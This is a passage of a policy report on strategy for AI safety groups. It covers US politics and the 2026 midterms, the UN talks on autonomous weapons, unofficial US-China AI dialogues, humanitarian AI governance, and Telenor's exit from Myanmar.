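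### Three paths when officials aren't listening

The three paths Jess Whittlestone recommends for this more common situation are to keep making the case, to find policies with a second benefit, and to prepare for a moment when officials become receptive.

Making the case for AI safety is slow, and a group can't easily tell whether it is working. It is still necessary, because a minister who has never heard of loss of control won't recognise an early example of it. This work suits groups with a public audience better than those whose influence depends on private meetings.

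Policies that also serve a goal the government already has can succeed sooner. For example, a government that dismisses talk of AI catastrophe may still want to stop foreign spies from stealing its companies' models. Better security against theft serves that goal and also improves safety, since a stolen model may lose its developer's safeguards. Whittlestone insists that the shared benefit be genuine. Officials will eventually notice if a group presents every old proposal as a way to compete with China, and the group may drop the parts of its agenda that don't fit. An independent evaluator, for example, could end up doing useful work on hacking while nobody pays for tests of whether models deceive their users.

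Preparation worked well in 2026, when Mythos and later incidents made both the administration and Congress more receptive. Officials who have to respond within weeks can't commission two years of research, so they are likely to use what already exists. But the June testing order was voluntary, and even the best-prepared safety group won't necessarily have the most influence in a crisis. Companies and defence agencies also have proposals ready, and they usually have easier access to the people writing the order.

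None of the three paths covers what a group should do if a government is actively hostile. A finance ministry with no interest in AI risk may still welcome a proposal that saves money, but officials who see safety groups as political enemies may reject the same proposal because of who sent it.

### Leicht on political leverage

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks the deeper problem is that safety groups lack political leverage and can no longer pass as neutral experts. In 2023, officials who knew little about advanced AI wanted advice, and safety researchers could offer it without seeming to belong to any side. Since then, many of these groups have campaigned for particular bills, such as California's SB 1047, against opposition from much of the industry. Politicians now have good reason to see them as one interest group among several.

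AI safety institutes are badly placed to respond to a hostile government. A trade union can deliver votes and a large employer can threaten to move jobs, but a safety institute has mostly had reports to offer. If a politician stops regarding those reports as impartial, the institute needs another way to make ignoring it politically damaging, and more research won't provide that by itself, however good it is.

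Leicht's criticism applies less to independent evaluators. Their findings can be useful to people who disagree about regulation, provided that they keep publishing results that are awkward for both sides. The criticism applies most to groups that want to advise officials as neutral experts while also campaigning for bills. Those groups would do better to separate the two jobs or admit that they are campaigning. Groups that openly campaign can still be accurate, and politicians are used to hearing from people with an agenda.

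His argument also looks weaker after 2026, because safety groups have gained some of the leverage they lacked. Public concern has grown, and campaign groups now spend large sums on elections. Groups that depend on this new support may lose more of their claim to neutrality.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

An organisation that tries to wait for a better political climate may run out of money first, as the Center for AI Policy did. The small Washington advocacy group, founded in 2023, drafted a bill to license the development of the most advanced AI and took its case directly to congressional offices. It couldn't raise enough money and closed in 2025, roughly a year before Congress became much more interested in such ideas. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that donors were spending too much on research into AI governance and too little on people who would persuade politicians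 to use it.

The donors may have thought that his group was asking for too much, or that others would do the job better, so the closure doesn't prove that he was right about them. But it does show that a group needs money to wait for a better opportunity. Suppose, for illustration, that each year has a 30% chance of bringing an event that makes Congress receptive. A group with enough money for 18 months has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.7^1.5) of still being open when the event comes. With enough money for four years, its chance rises to 76% (1 − 0.7^4).

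A funder that wants policy proposals to be ready for a crisis should fund a group for several years at a time, even if the group has little to show for most of those years. The funder can check whether the group is using the time well by asking whether officials know its staff and whether its draft laws are up to date. If the group has to close, it should hand its drafts and contacts to another organisation. Some of the value of those contacts will be lost anyway, because congressional staff tend to trust the people they have met.

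### Safety groups in the 2026 elections

By 2026 some people who worried about AI had stopped relying on persuasion and were paying for election campaigns. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up Public First to back candidates who favoured safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. On the other side, Leading the Future, a group of political action committees backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It supported candidates who opposed strict state regulation of AI.

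In the November midterms the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, said that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also said that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because a group can do well by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Nobody has yet shown how many seats pro-safety money changed, if any.

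The industry's failure to defeat every candidate it attacked may have changed how other politicians behave. A large campaign fund is partly meant to frighten candidates who haven't yet taken a position. If the industry had seemed to win every time, other legislators might have avoided the subject. A visible failure makes it safer to support regulation, even for politicians whom no safety group has helped.

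Anthropic's donation raises a problem of independence, because some of the money for pro-safety campaigns came from a frontier developer that the resulting laws would regulate. Anthropic may sincerely want those laws, but it could also prefer rules that it can satisfy more easily than a smaller rival can. Safety groups that accept such money should disclose it prominently and be willing to support a bill that Anthropic dislikes. Charities face tighter legal limits on election work, as described earlier, so a research charity and a campaign fund need to be separate in practice as well as on paper.

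### Patience, partisanship or the states

The evidence that safety groups should respond to the election by allying themselves with the Democrats is weak. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, so a strong federal AI law will probably need Republican votes or his signature. A group that joins one party's coalition also risks losing its access whenever the other party wins. Staying out of party politics makes accusations of partisanship harder to believe, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company when he banned it, although it had spent two years helping the military.

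Supporting individual candidates from both parties is easier to defend, because it rewards politicians for taking a position on AI without asking them to agree about anything else. A campaign fund that could find only Democrats to support would be partisan, even if it called itself nonpartisan. But Republican politicians have their own reasons to care about AI, including child safety, local control and distrust of large technology companies.

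State governments have the best record of passing binding rules while the federal government has been indifferent. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both states weakened what safety advocates had first proposed, but unlike the White House accord, these laws apply whether or not a company wants to cooperate.

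A small group can also achieve more in a state than at the federal level. It has fewer legislators to persuade, and one state can act even if the others do nothing. Encode, for example, campaigned for SB 53 in California. Developers that sell to Californians can't easily ignore the state's rules, so those rules can affect what they do elsewhere.

The federal government can still undo much of what organisations achieve in the states. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which shows how unpopular the ban was. But that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States also have no say over how the Pentagon uses AI and can't negotiate a treaty with China, so a campaign limited to state governments would not address some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

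Most American nonprofits without good federal access should probably put their next year of campaigning into the states, while keeping a few people in Washington with draft bills ready. They have an unusually good reason to keep those people now, because the new Congress takes office in January and will need staff who understand AI. Groups that can't pay for both could share the work: one could maintain contacts in Congress while another supplies model laws to the states. An evaluator that needs the federal government's cooperation should be more careful about joining either campaign, but it can publish evidence for both campaigns to use.

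## Should organisations stay in international talks that one state can block?

The talks on autonomous weapons are the longest-running attempt to write international law about a military use of AI. These weapons attack without a human decision, so the person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for such weapons, but its refusal didn't bind any other company or army. A treaty could bind many of them. Campaign groups have been asking for one for more than a decade, mostly in a forum where any one government can block an agreement, and they now have to decide how much more time to give that forum.

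### The convention and its consensus rule

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains that the convention is a framework for separate protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon. The five existing protocols cover subjects such as blinding lasers and unexploded munitions left by wars. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons, so his reports on the talks are detailed but not neutral.

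The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Any party can therefore veto a decision by objecting. Most of the drafting happens in a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of officials and advisers from the member governments, which also works by consensus. The group reports to the parties, who decide what it should do next at an annual meeting or a five-yearly review conference. A state can therefore block a proposal either in the expert group or later, when the group reports to the parties.

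Even without this rule, a protocol would bind only the countries that accept it, so Russia could let the others negotiate a ban and then stay out. The veto mainly protects Russia from the embarrassment of using a weapon that most other countries have outlawed. This weakens the usual defence of the rule, which is that military powers wouldn't join a forum that could outvote them, and that rules without them would do little good.

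### From the 2021 deadlock to the 2026 conference

Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014. By the review conference of December 2021, 40 countries had called for new law. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The conference gave experts ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct got little support.

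Procedure became another way to slow the talks. In November 2023 Russia objected to the presence of observers, so the parties held their whole annual meeting informally and settled its outcome behind closed doors, according to *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. The parties did tell the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, but the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* dismissed this as an illusion of movement.

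The experts finished the text in the early hours of 5 September 2026. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and restricts systems that can't comply. Human Rights Watch complains in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by removing references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable or explainable.

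The states that objected could block agreement, but they also gave reasons. At an earlier session, the United States said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term, not a requirement of existing law, and Russia called the phrase subjective, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A loosely worded rule could also cover missile defences that fire automatically because no human could react in time.

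In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable running to 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to ask the convention's parties to start negotiating (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

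The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026). A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The majority gave way, mostly during the last night, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

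| Stage | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly spelling out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
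| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate", by consensus | An instrument |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorised any negotiations. The parties announced their agreement at 4:30 in the morning. According to the Turkish news site Anews, the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding.

Russia led the resistance, but Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO members were willing to accept a protocol. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless some of these governments would have accepted a treaty they didn't particularly want. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had acted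 in bad faith, whereas the Americans had looked for a compromise.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, Anews reports. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it didn't set out the steps needed to adopt new rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

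Both the praise and the complaints have some basis. The experts' task has grown from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. This is progress, but it is slow, and armies are moving faster. The UN says drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. People still controlled those drones remotely, but the Red Cross and others fear that the next ones will choose their own targets.

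### Staying to press for a stronger text

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". The states accepted such a mandate anyway. If the coalition goes back to Geneva in 2027, it should explain what it now hopes to achieve there.

An organisation could give several good reasons for staying. The countries that build most of these weapons attend the talks, and a government will find it harder to disown a text that it has accepted. Despite its cuts, the September text says that human control is necessary, and neither Russia nor the United States blocked it. The convention's 1995 protocol also banned lasers designed to blind people before armies used them widely, and the United States dropped its resistance shortly before the parties adopted the protocol. But blinding lasers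 were a minor weapon that generals could easily give up, and few generals think that about autonomous drones.

Campaign groups also have little to gain by walking out. They have no vote, and Russia would hardly mind if they left. Their leverage comes mostly from helping friendly governments with drafting and from telling the public who is blocking what. Both are easier if the groups attend the talks, provided they are allowed into the discussions. In November the parties shut campaigners and other observers out of many discussions. Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of countries that haven't joined the convention.

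The main drawback of staying is delay. A government that doesn't want a treaty can say that the experts should finish before anyone starts work elsewhere. When the parties gave the experts their previous mandate, Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the mandate tied the convention to a low level of ambition until 2026. The new mandate could do the same until 2028. Campaigners can limit the damage by saying publicly, every time they speak in Geneva, that the talks are no reason to delay work elsewhere.

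The convention also has a little-used procedure that gets around part of the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference follows. By September, 70 parties had said they supported negotiations.

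The proposal would fail if six of the 70 states hesitated to call a conference over the objections of the United States and Russia. The states at such a conference would also have to settle how to take decisions, and they might bring back the veto. Still, trying Article 8 would show which governments are prepared to do what they have called for in speeches, and campaigners could ask for it without leaving the forum.

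### A treaty without the military powers

Human Rights Watch concluded in 2021 that countries needed a different route and pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In both cases, governments that wanted a ban gave up on the convention and negotiated one among themselves.

In 1996 the convention's parties tightened their landmine rules but still allowed armies to use mines against people. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing countries to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 did. More than 160 countries have now joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, partly because several wars had ended.

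The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty may still have influenced the United States, which hardly used antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. It evidently didn't restrain Russia, which has laid enormous numbers in Ukraine. Recorded casualties rose above 6,000 again in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced they were leaving the treaty. Le Poidevin, writing for Reuters in March 2026, attributes these withdrawals to Russian threats.

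Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the convention's parties failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. Countries adopted the resulting treaty in 2008, and more than 110 have joined. They have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which held about 179 million small bombs. Russia and Ukraine, which hadn't joined, both used cluster munitions after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania left this treaty too.

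A separate treaty also gave its members a standard to defend inside the old forum. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a weaker protocol on cluster munitions under the convention. Many countries that had already accepted the ban rejected the protocol because it would have made some of the banned weapons look lawful. The consensus rule had usually worked against the campaigners, but this time it let those countries block the proposal.

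These treaties changed what their members did, and probably what some outsiders did in peacetime. They didn't stop a non-member that was fighting a major war, and some members left when they felt threatened. An autonomous weapons treaty would begin in the conditions where the older ones have done worst, since both sides in Ukraine are already using such weapons and trying to improve them.

It would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count mines and watch them being destroyed. Autonomy often depends on software, and two drones with the same hardware may differ only in whether the program waits for a person to press a button. An army could promise to keep that step and then quickly remove it. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told WUWM that criminals and armed groups can buy or build some of these weapons, so cutting off exports wouldn't work as well as it did for mines.

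A treaty among willing states could still set a standard for joint operations, arms purchases and trials for war crimes. Manufacturers that sell to many countries might build their products to meet that standard. The treaty would achieve most if it included a few countries with serious drone industries, such as Turkey or South Korea. Campaigners should probably put more effort into persuading those two than into signing up another 20 countries that have no such weapons.

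### Moving to the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so neither Russia nor the United States can block it alone. It includes the many states that never joined the weapons convention. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) argues that the Assembly also gives more room to subjects the Geneva talks have neglected, such as human rights, ethics and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. In May 2025, 96 countries took part in the Assembly's first meeting on these weapons, and campaign groups attended.

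The most encouraging precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a UN conference that needed consensus. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three. Years of work under the consensus rule had produced a text that nearly every state could accept. Campaigners who hope to do the same with autonomous weapons have a strong reason to keep improving the Geneva text, even if they expect Russia to block it.

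Votes in the Assembly are easy to misread, though. Its 2024 resolution had the support of 166 countries, but it only arranged more discussions because a few countries, notably the United States, strongly opposed treaty negotiations. In October 2026, 163 countries voted to ask the weapons convention to negotiate "an instrument", but some of them might vote against moving the negotiations to New York or making the result binding. Opposition has also grown. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no in 2024, and the United States and Israel joined them in 2026.

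The UN General Assembly cannot make countries join a treaty. In 2017 a conference it had called adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with 122 countries in favour, but no country that has nuclear weapons has signed it.

Campaign groups can pursue more than one of these routes. Stop Killer Robots says that the forum matters less than starting negotiations, which seems right. Groups could sensibly keep a small team in Geneva to defend the text while most of their staff build a group of governments willing to negotiate elsewhere. Those governments should set a deadline. For example, if the experts' first sessions in 2027 produce no draft containing prohibitions, the governments could put a resolution to the Assembly that autumn rather than wait for 2028. Russia may ignore that threat too, but the American delegates who were looking for a compromise in November might prefer a text they had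 helped to write.

### How unofficial dialogues work

AI safety organisations can also talk to people in rival countries without waiting for a government mandate. In an unofficial dialogue, experts meet as individuals, so they can test ideas that a government official couldn't mention without appearing to make an offer. Each side can also find out what worries the other.

The best known of these on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior scientists from China and Western countries. Participants have included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest award and teaches in Beijing. Small, invited groups talk in private for a few days and then publish a signed statement, so outsiders can see what they agreed on but not what they argued about.

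The first four meetings took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing the participants agreed on several red lines. For example, no AI system should help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Venice statement asked countries to set up authorities that could detect and respond to AI emergencies, and to agree on how to prepare for them together. The Shanghai statement called for red lines that countries could verify.

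These statements are useful evidence that leading Chinese and Western scientists share some fears about losing control of AI. They are less useful as evidence about governments or companies, because the organisers chose people who were willing to come and few signatories run a company that trains frontier models.

Between such meetings, Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, translates and explains Chinese policy for foreign readers, publishes reports on AI safety in China, and advises Chinese developers. In 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, which includes thresholds that a model shouldn't cross. The framework gave a Chinese laboratory something specific to follow, and it gave foreigners something they could check, which a joint statement usually doesn't. But any organisation in Beijing depends on the government's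 tolerance, so outsiders shouldn't read much into what Concordia AI doesn't say.

The UN hosts some unofficial talks. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) describes a roundtable on AI and security that the UN's disarmament research institute started with Microsoft in March 2024. The roundtable includes experts from China, Russia, the United States and Britain, and from countries such as Kenya and Ecuador that smaller dialogues usually leave out. One of its Chinese participants warned that it had trouble with funding.

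### The record of Pugwash

Organisers of AI dialogues often cite the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet in 1955, and 22 people attended the first conference in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. Participants came as individuals and kept the discussions private.

Pugwash probably helped with two agreements. In the early 1960s American and Soviet participants worked on the idea of "black boxes", sealed automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal secret underground nuclear tests. Their work made the technical problem easier to discuss. The two governments discussed the detectors but couldn't resolve their political disagreement over inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests out.

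Missile defence is a stronger case. From the mid-1960s, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that these defences would make both countries less safe, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many Soviet scientists found this absurd at first, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still telling the Americans that defences were harmless. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits contacts between scientists with a real part in changing Soviet policy. Cost and the difficulty of building a defence that worked must have mattered too.

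Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had helped run it from the start. Pugwash's influence depended on participants whose leaders would listen to them, and in the Soviet Union these were people the government had approved. They could pass ideas to their government effectively, though they were poor critics of it. An AI dialogue that invites only independent-minded academics may have more honest discussions but less influence on governments.

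The comparison fails in one important way. In 1957 governments owned the nuclear weapons and employed most of the experts, whereas today companies build the most capable AI models and know most about how they behave. A dialogue between professors and retired officials may therefore lack the people with the relevant facts. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at Geneva's Graduate Institute, recommends inviting the engineers who develop models instead of company lobbyists.

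### Objections to talking with rivals

The most serious objection is that participants could give away information that helps a rival's army or intelligence services. A method for measuring how well a model can hack, for example, may also show how to make it hack better. Even participants who reveal nothing can get into trouble at home. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a staff report that treated Pugwash as an opening for Soviet propaganda. An American evaluator that meets Chinese researchers today might lose the trust of the agencies it works with.

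Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing the subject carefully and taking legal advice on export controls. Ebner and colleagues found that experts thought cooperation was most feasible on less sensitive matters such as reporting incidents and agreeing on names for risks. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model should probably send someone who hasn't seen it. METR's system of codenames and restricted access would make that fairly easy.

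A government can also host famous foreign scientists for a dialogue, publicise their praise for international cooperation and change nothing at home. The Shanghai meeting took place just before China's largest AI conference, which gave the authorities an obvious opportunity for this kind of publicity. American companies can do something similar by paying for a dialogue while lobbying against binding rules. The best protection is for organisations to use the meeting's statement to ask for something the host hasn't already agreed to do. If the host insists on approving the text, or will accept only general remarks about cooperation, an organisation should not sign.

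Unofficial talks can't bind anyone either. A professor in Beijing can't commit the Chinese army, and Bengio can't commit OpenAI. Ebner and colleagues call informal diplomacy a bridge to binding rules, not a substitute for them. This is a good reason not to count a signed statement as a success in itself, but it doesn't make the talks pointless. The participants in Geneva could bind their governments, yet after five days they had agreed only to "elaborate", so having that power doesn't guarantee a substantive agreement.

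### The official talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments began talking more directly about AI in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government had mentioned this agreement in a written statement.

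The talks in Shenzhen and Geneva happened in the same week. Antena 3 reports that American delegates in Geneva mentioned that the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, while still resisting a binding treaty on the subject. The US administration may be willing to promise China something that it won't accept in a binding treaty. It may also have wanted something reassuring to say in Geneva. Until somebody publishes a text, nobody outside the two governments can tell how much either side has promised.

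Nobody has published evidence that an unofficial meeting led to the September announcement. The incident channel resembles what the scientists in Venice had asked for two years earlier, and the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been running a dialogue on military AI since 2019. But the governments had more immediate reasons to act. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and the heads of the leading developers were calling for a slowdown. Officials could also build on Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

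With an official channel, unofficial groups no longer need to persuade the two governments to talk, which used to be much of their purpose. But the officials who run the channel will have to decide what counts as an incident, how soon to report one and how much to reveal about the model involved. Chinese and American researchers could draft answers together in a few months, using incidents that are already public. Funders can then check whether officials on both sides have requested the drafts or sent comments. If neither government has shown interest after a year or two, the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

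## How should an organisation work in a fragile country, and how should it leave?

Even a strong AI treaty would achieve little in a country where nobody can enforce it. A data protection law doesn't protect anyone if the regulator has no budget and judges are afraid of the security services. An evaluator working there has to build its safeguards into the system and the contract, because it can't count on the courts.

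Good technical advice can also make a bad government more effective. Software that accurately matches aid records to stop people collecting twice can help the police find a dissident's family. People who need the aid can rarely refuse to give their details. If they complain about a mistake, they may attract the attention of the officials they fear, so an evaluator can learn very little from a lack of complaints. Foreign staff can usually fly home when the work goes wrong, but local colleagues and partner groups still have to deal with whoever objected to it.

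### The SAFE AI framework

The CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, thinks existing AI rules don't fit wars and fragile states. In *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue that the EU's AI Act, the American standards agency's risk framework and the OECD's principles overlook conditions there. People often can't see that AI has influenced a decision about them, and they have few ways to challenge it. Even the best-run aid agency can't close this gap alone, because it can't independently verify its own claims or fully inspect a system it buys from a supplier. McElhinney and her co-authors want independent checks like those for aircraft and medicines.

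A refugee mistakenly dropped from a food list may have nowhere else to go. Outside checks on AI are weak in rich countries too, but a European who is wrongly refused a loan can complain to a regulator and try another bank.

CDAC and two partners published the SAFE AI framework in May 2026 with British government funding. In *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) sort uses of AI into three tiers and tell organisations to choose the higher tier when in doubt.

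| Tier | Use of AI | Typical time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal, advisory and easy to reverse | 1–2 days | Basic safeguards and a short record |
| 2 | Influences priorities, with human oversight | 1–2 weeks | Full impact assessment, technical checks and some community involvement |
| 3 | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | The same checks, full community involvement and continuous monitoring, probably with outside specialists |

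Organisations record their decisions, risks and safeguards on a "Transparency Card", which they publish and keep up to date. The team that builds a system shouldn't also approve its use. Contracts with suppliers should include a right to audit the system, even after the contract ends. This right would be especially useful to an organisation that has to leave.

The framework also treats refusing to use AI as a responsible choice. An organisation should pause, redesign or stop if it can't fix any of the following problems:

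- People have no accessible way to challenge a decision or seek a remedy.
- Nobody is clearly accountable for the system.
- The system uses old data in ways people wouldn't expect.
- It has a disproportionate effect on people who can't opt out.
- It replaces essential human judgement.
- The main reason for using it is urgency, cost or pressure from donors.

Taken literally, the opt-out condition would rule out almost any system for allocating aid, since hungry people can't refuse food. In practice, each organisation decides for itself whether it has reduced this problem enough. That makes outside checking important, but when CDAC published the framework, its independent audit service was still only planned.

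In fieldwork at Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and Kalobeyei settlement, CDAC found that token consultation came from the unequal power of aid agencies and refugees, rather than from any lack of knowledge about AI among refugees. The fieldwork helped shape the SAFE AI framework but didn't test whether it works. There seems to be no published evidence yet that organisations using SAFE AI harm fewer people. For now it is a sensible checklist, and its list of reasons to refuse is probably the most useful part for an AI safety organisation.

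### Governments that few safety groups advise

Most AI safety groups focus on Washington, London and Brussels. People who want them to work more with governments in Africa, Latin America and Asia point out that few others do, so one well-argued submission may influence how a ministry thinks about AI. If countries can't agree on global rules, national ones will matter more. In many of these countries, the state is also the most important user of risky AI, through its police and welfare offices.

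These governments also vote in the UN General Assembly and other international bodies. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) recommends that the African Union take part in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, because African policymakers now discuss their concerns mostly in private. It also recommends national bodies to oversee AI and more cooperation among developing countries.

Work in Africa reduces catastrophic risk mostly indirectly, since the continent has only about 2% of the world's data centres and no leading frontier developer. A safety group can do more there about surveillance and unfair welfare systems. A group whose mandate covers only catastrophic risks should check whether this work fits that mandate.

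The greater worry is that the organisation might help an abusive state. In June 2024 Kenyans protested against a tax bill, and some activists built a chatbot to explain it clause by clause. Networks of accounts, many of them new, spread pro-government messages with AI-generated pictures, some showing protesters carrying Russian flags. Tombe and Kilungu report that the government ordered an internet shutdown and faced accusations of making online critics disappear. Kenya's human rights commission recorded 82 detentions after June 2024, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025.

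A national AI oversight body would belong to the same state. Tombe and Kilungu recognise this difficulty and say oversight needs strong institutions that obey their own rules. Without them, even a reasonable law could do harm. During the Kenyan protests, for example, a fake video showed President William Ruto admitting that he had failed to rule the country. Officials could use a law against AI disinformation to prosecute whoever made the video while ignoring false pictures that helped the government.

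The shortage of foreign advisers is also a reason for caution, because few outsiders would notice if a government misused the advice. Safety groups should choose carefully what they advise on and whom they advise. Helping a parliament write rules for buying AI, or an ombudsman examine a welfare system, is usually safer than helping a ministry connect its databases. As a rough test, a group can ask whether it would still give the advice if it knew the security service would read it and run the project.

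### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The army wanted Telenor to switch on equipment for listening to communications as they happened. It also demanded records about particular customers, which showed things such as whom they had called but not what they had said.

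Telenor had installed and tested the listening equipment before the coup but refused to activate it. Telenor said in 2021 that it could no longer stay because activation would involve equipment under Norwegian and international sanctions and would breach its own standards. But the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) finds that after the coup Telenor complied with every request for customer records. It received 153 requests in 2021, including some from before the coup, and one request could cover several customers.

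The company considered returning its licence, shutting down the network at once or selling the business. It decided a sale would do the least damage, because customers, hospitals and banks would keep their service and employees would keep their jobs. On 8 July 2021 it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

Less than three weeks later, 474 civil society groups in Myanmar objected through SOMO, a Dutch research organisation. SOMO's *Complaint to the Norwegian National Contact Point under the Specific Instance Procedure* (2021) accused Telenor of breaching the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies in the way it was leaving. The groups feared for the safety of customers whose records would go to the buyer, and stayed anonymous because the army might punish them. The contact point, the Norwegian body that handles such complaints, can mediate and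 make recommendations, but it can't order a company to pay compensation.

The sale then became more dangerous. By November the army was expected to insist on a local majority owner, and M1 found a partner with close ties to the army, Shwe Byain Phyu. Telenor had defended the sale partly by arguing that it would preserve a phone company independent of the military. That argument no longer held, but Telenor completed the sale on 25 March 2022. The new owners got the customer records and the listening equipment.

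Critics asked Telenor to delete the records before it left. Telenor's *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data and break* says that the law required the company to keep them, even if it gave up its licence, and that employees who broke the law or disobeyed the army could be in serious danger. It adds that the company's managers couldn't leave the country without official approval while the sale was under review.

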